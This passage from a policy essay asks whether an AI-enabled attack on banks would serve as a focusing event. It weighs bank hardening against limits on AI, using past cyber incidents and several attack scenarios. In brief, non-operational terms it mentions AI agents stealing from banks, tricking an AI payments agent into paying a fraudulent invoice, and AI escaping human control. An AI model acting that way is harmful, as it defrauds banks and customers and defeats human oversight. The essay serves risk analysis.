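Political scientists have studied similar questions about disasters, and they call a disaster that pushes a problem onto the political agenda a focusing event. Birkland's *After Disaster* examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. The event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that harm is possible, it affects a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract.

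Bank thefts often fail the last condition because banks can keep them quiet. Wells Fargo and Banco del Austro knew about the 2015 theft in Ecuador for more than a year before the public did. By the time a bank announces a theft, it can often say it has already fixed the problem. An outage is harder to hide because customers notice when their cards stop working.

Even an event that meets every condition may change little. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings seldom change policy despite attracting enormous attention. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on very divisive issues, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research which found that experience of several events makes change possible, while single events tend not to.

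A government can pass new laws after a crisis without having learned much from it. Between March and the third quarter of 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19, one of them worth $2 trillion. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the effects of the pandemic and did not try to prevent another. The pandemic was still going on, so it was early to expect laws aimed at preventing the next one. But a government could respond to an attack on a bank in the same way, by compensating customers and paying for repairs while other banks still had the same weakness.

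### Six things that have to go right

The argument that an attack on finance would work as a warning shot depends on six steps. Each step has failed, or nearly failed, in at least one real case.

| What has to happen | A case that tests it |
|---|---|
| The attack is survivable | Ransomware cut ICBC's US brokerage off from settlement, but the Treasury market kept working |
| People notice it and trace it to AI | A week after the Korean breaches became known, regulators still only suspected AI |
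| They draw the right lesson | Firms that learned only to patch Windows after WannaCry could still lose their networks to NotPetya |
| Those who learn it can act | Equifax ordered an urgent fix but didn't know where it was running the flawed software |
| They act before a stronger attack | Home Depot finished encrypting card data after thieves had been inside its systems for about five months |
| What they do addresses the danger | SWIFT's controls could not have stopped the cash-machine withdrawals that made up most of the Cosmos Bank theft |

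If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time. Improving the weakest step would help most. If five steps had a 90% chance and the sixth 30%, the overall chance would be 18%. Making one of the strong steps certain would raise this only to 20%, but doubling the weak one to 60% would raise it to 35%.

Nobody has measured these chances, and multiplying them is too pessimistic in two ways. It treats the outcome as all or nothing, although only half of all banks might harden. It also assumes a single attack. If each attack had an independent 26% chance of working as a warning, at least one of three would work about 60% of the time. This fits the finding that change follows accumulated experience. However, each failed warning uses up time and may lead people to regard such attacks as normal.

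The second step also combines noticing an attack with recognizing that AI was involved, which don't always have to go together. A bank has to notice that intruders used a flaw in its payment software, but it can fix the flaw without knowing whether a person or an AI exploited it. People need to know about AI's role only if they are supposed to do something about AI.

### Hardening banks and restraining AI

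People who hope for a warning shot often want it to lead either banks and their suppliers to strengthen their defenses, or governments and AI companies to limit how capable AI becomes and who can use it. Bankers and their supervisors mostly want stronger defenses, while most of the writers on AI risk discussed above want limits on AI and care about an attack on finance mainly as a way to get them.

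The financial sector can harden even if AI development isn't restrained, because hardening requires less of everyone. A bank that installs a patch gets some of the benefit even if its competitors do nothing, while an AI company that stops developing stronger models may lose customers to one that continues. Financial supervisors already have powers over banks and can use them within one country. Limiting AI development would require new powers in many places, and the limits would have to hold in every country able to build the strongest models.

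Hardening is also easier because engineers can usually work out what failed. *Will There Be Warning Shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify the probable causes and change the spacecraft because they understood its parts. AI developers can't examine a model's misbehaviour this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. A bank's position is closer to NASA's if it discovers the intrusion while it still has the records.

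Successful hardening could even weaken the case for limiting AI. Suppose AI-enabled attacks cost a country's banks $8 billion a year, and a strict limit on AI would end them but cost the economy $5 billion a year. Legislators who considered only the banks would favour the limit. If the banks then spent $1 billion a year on hardening and cut their losses to $2 billion, the limit could save them at most $3 billion a year in losses and hardening, and the same legislators would reject it. But if the same AI models could help someone make a dangerous virus, hardening the banks would not have reduced that risk.

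Banks may also come to depend on the technology that critics want to limit. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that people will most likely respond to an attack by using more AI for defence. It quotes Anthropic, which said it kept releasing models after the 2025 espionage campaign because the abilities the attackers had used also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". A bank that relies on a frontier model to find flaws in its systems has a reason to want the next model quickly, especially if attackers will soon have something similar.

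If pressure for restraint fades because the thefts have stopped, someone who worries about stolen savings would consider that a success, but someone who worries about AI escaping human control would think the warning had been wasted on the wrong problem.

Pressure for restraint could also grow if hardening fails. If banks spend heavily and the attacks continue, people may start to doubt that AI-assisted defence can keep up, as *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* acknowledges. Some measures also combine restraint with hardening. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, it restrained the use of a model and gave defenders time to fix flaws, though it did not stop anyone from building a stronger model.

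### Four attacks and the likely response

An AI agent might steal $100 million from one bank through a flaw that already has a patch. This attack would be a weak warning, even for other banks, because it would be easy to survive and dismiss. The victim would probably buy more protection, and many other banks would fix the flaw within weeks. Some would leave it open for months, as users of the Citrix gateway did after the attack on ICBC. Reporters would reasonably ask why the bank had not installed the patch, so the coverage would focus on one bank's carelessness more than on AI.

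A break-in at a supplier that serves 300 banks would get a stronger response, because a few organisations could act for all of them. The supplier could fix its product, and a central bank could limit payments, as Brazil's did 67 days after the C&M theft. Raising every supplier's standards would take a year or more, and thieves might rob a second supplier in the meantime. People would probably conclude that regulators should supervise suppliers more closely. That lesson is useful but may be too narrow, as Brazil's first rules were. Pressure to restrain AI would be modest unless the supplier was an AI company.

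Disruption of many banks at once comes closest to Birkland's definition. If cards and transfers failed across a country for three days, officials and the public would learn of it at the same time and couldn't blame a single bank. Emergency orders could follow within weeks, as they did after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Banks would probably get money for backups and ways to keep basic payments running. This is also the attack most likely to produce serious demands to restrict AI.

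An AI-enabled attack on finance would work as a warning shot only if it lasted long enough for people to feel its effects. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares the Colonial Pipeline attack with a 2015 cyberattack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, but it made little lasting impression outside the security profession, whereas Americans remembered the queues for petrol. An attack that stopped card payments for an afternoon might be forgotten as quickly as the Ukrainian one.

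If a hostile government was behind the disruption, the public would be angrier at that government than at AI, and leaders might want stronger AI to compete with it. The staff who would have to harden the banks would be busy restoring them. An attack large enough to change AI policy may also be too large to count on surviving. Of the four attacks, this attack is the least certain to be survivable, because frightened customers might withdraw their money from banks that were still working.

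Finance may not be the first sector to suffer a major AI-enabled attack. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts in February what such an attack would look like, and several pointed to water and electricity. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, listed utilities, communications, health care and transport, and expected attackers to concentrate on a few targets or one industry. Banks might still learn from an attack on a power company, as they did from the one on Sony Pictures, but they took two years after the Sony attack to announce Sheltered Harbor.

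The fourth possibility is that no single event stands out. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, told Axios that the long-expected attack would more likely be "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy" than a dramatic new kind of break-in. She expects attackers to feed false information to autonomous systems, so that an AI working as designed takes a harmful action. At a bank, this might mean tricking an AI payments agent into paying a fraudulent invoice, and the payment would look like thousands of others.

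The later attacks in Korea and India mostly fit this forecast, because they seem to have relied on familiar weaknesses. But AI models have since taken over a well-defended test network, so a dramatic attack has also become easier.

If fraud grew by 2% a month, it would be 27% higher after a year and 61% higher after two, yet no month would look much worse than the one before. DeLeo and colleagues explain that politicians learn about slow problems through statistics instead of a sudden shock, though statistics that worsen fast enough can affect them in much the same way as a shock. A bank regulator that published fraud figures once a year might take two years to be sure of the trend.

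Still, slow fraud has sometimes led to hardening without a warning shot. In 2011, two years before the Target theft, Visa set a deadline for chip cards. The losses were measurable, and the card networks could decide who paid them. A steady rise in AI-enabled fraud might lead to a similar change, such as making banks bear more of their customers' losses. That change would probably take years and would put little pressure on AI companies. Easterly does not want such pressure, and told Axios that "the answer isn't fear or slowdown" but safer design, with human oversight and limits on what AI systems can do by themselves.

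### The best reply on each side

People who expect warning shots to help think a crisis only has to give an opportunity to people who already have a plan, not convince everyone. The Exxon Valdez spill did this when it ended the deadlock in Congress. An attack on finance could be one of several events, each of which makes the next harder to explain away. A commenter on Soares's post adds that AI companies might slow down voluntarily after a frightening event, even if governments did nothing. A response aimed at the wrong cause could also help. If Congress passed rules to stop bank fraud, for example, those rules could slow the development of more dangerous systems.

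*Will There Be Warning Shots?* partly accepts this last point. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Similarly, politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but only if they wanted the ban before the disaster.

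This is also the sceptics' best reply, because if a crisis mostly advances plans that already exist, its effect depends on which plans are ready and who supports them. After an attack on banks, the plans most ready would be for patching, backups and AI-assisted defence, all of which companies already sell. A plan to limit AI development would have to compete with these and face an industry with a great deal to lose. People also might not apply the lesson to superintelligence. *Will There Be Warning Shots?* argues that any AI whose attack people survive is almost certainly much weaker than a superintelligence, so people may conclude that the problem is criminals, or that the model was not clever enough to notice that criminals were misusing it.

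Both replies are convincing, one about hardening and the other about limits on AI. Past attacks on finance support the hopeful view of hardening, at least where one authority could act for a whole sector. They give almost no reason to expect governments to limit AI, because none of them led governments to limit a technology that attackers had used. This is only weak evidence that governments wouldn't limit AI, though, since earlier attackers mostly used ordinary computers and software that nobody would have proposed to ban.

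The two sides largely agree about preparation. Elmore wants campaigners to explain the danger before a disaster, and a commenter on Elmore's post suggests keeping finished policy proposals in reserve. Central banks could fairly easily decide in advance how far to limit payments after a break-in at a supplier, who would give the order and how to exempt urgent transfers. With such a plan in place on 30 June 2025, Brazil's central bank could have limited transfers before thieves reached the second supplier two months later.
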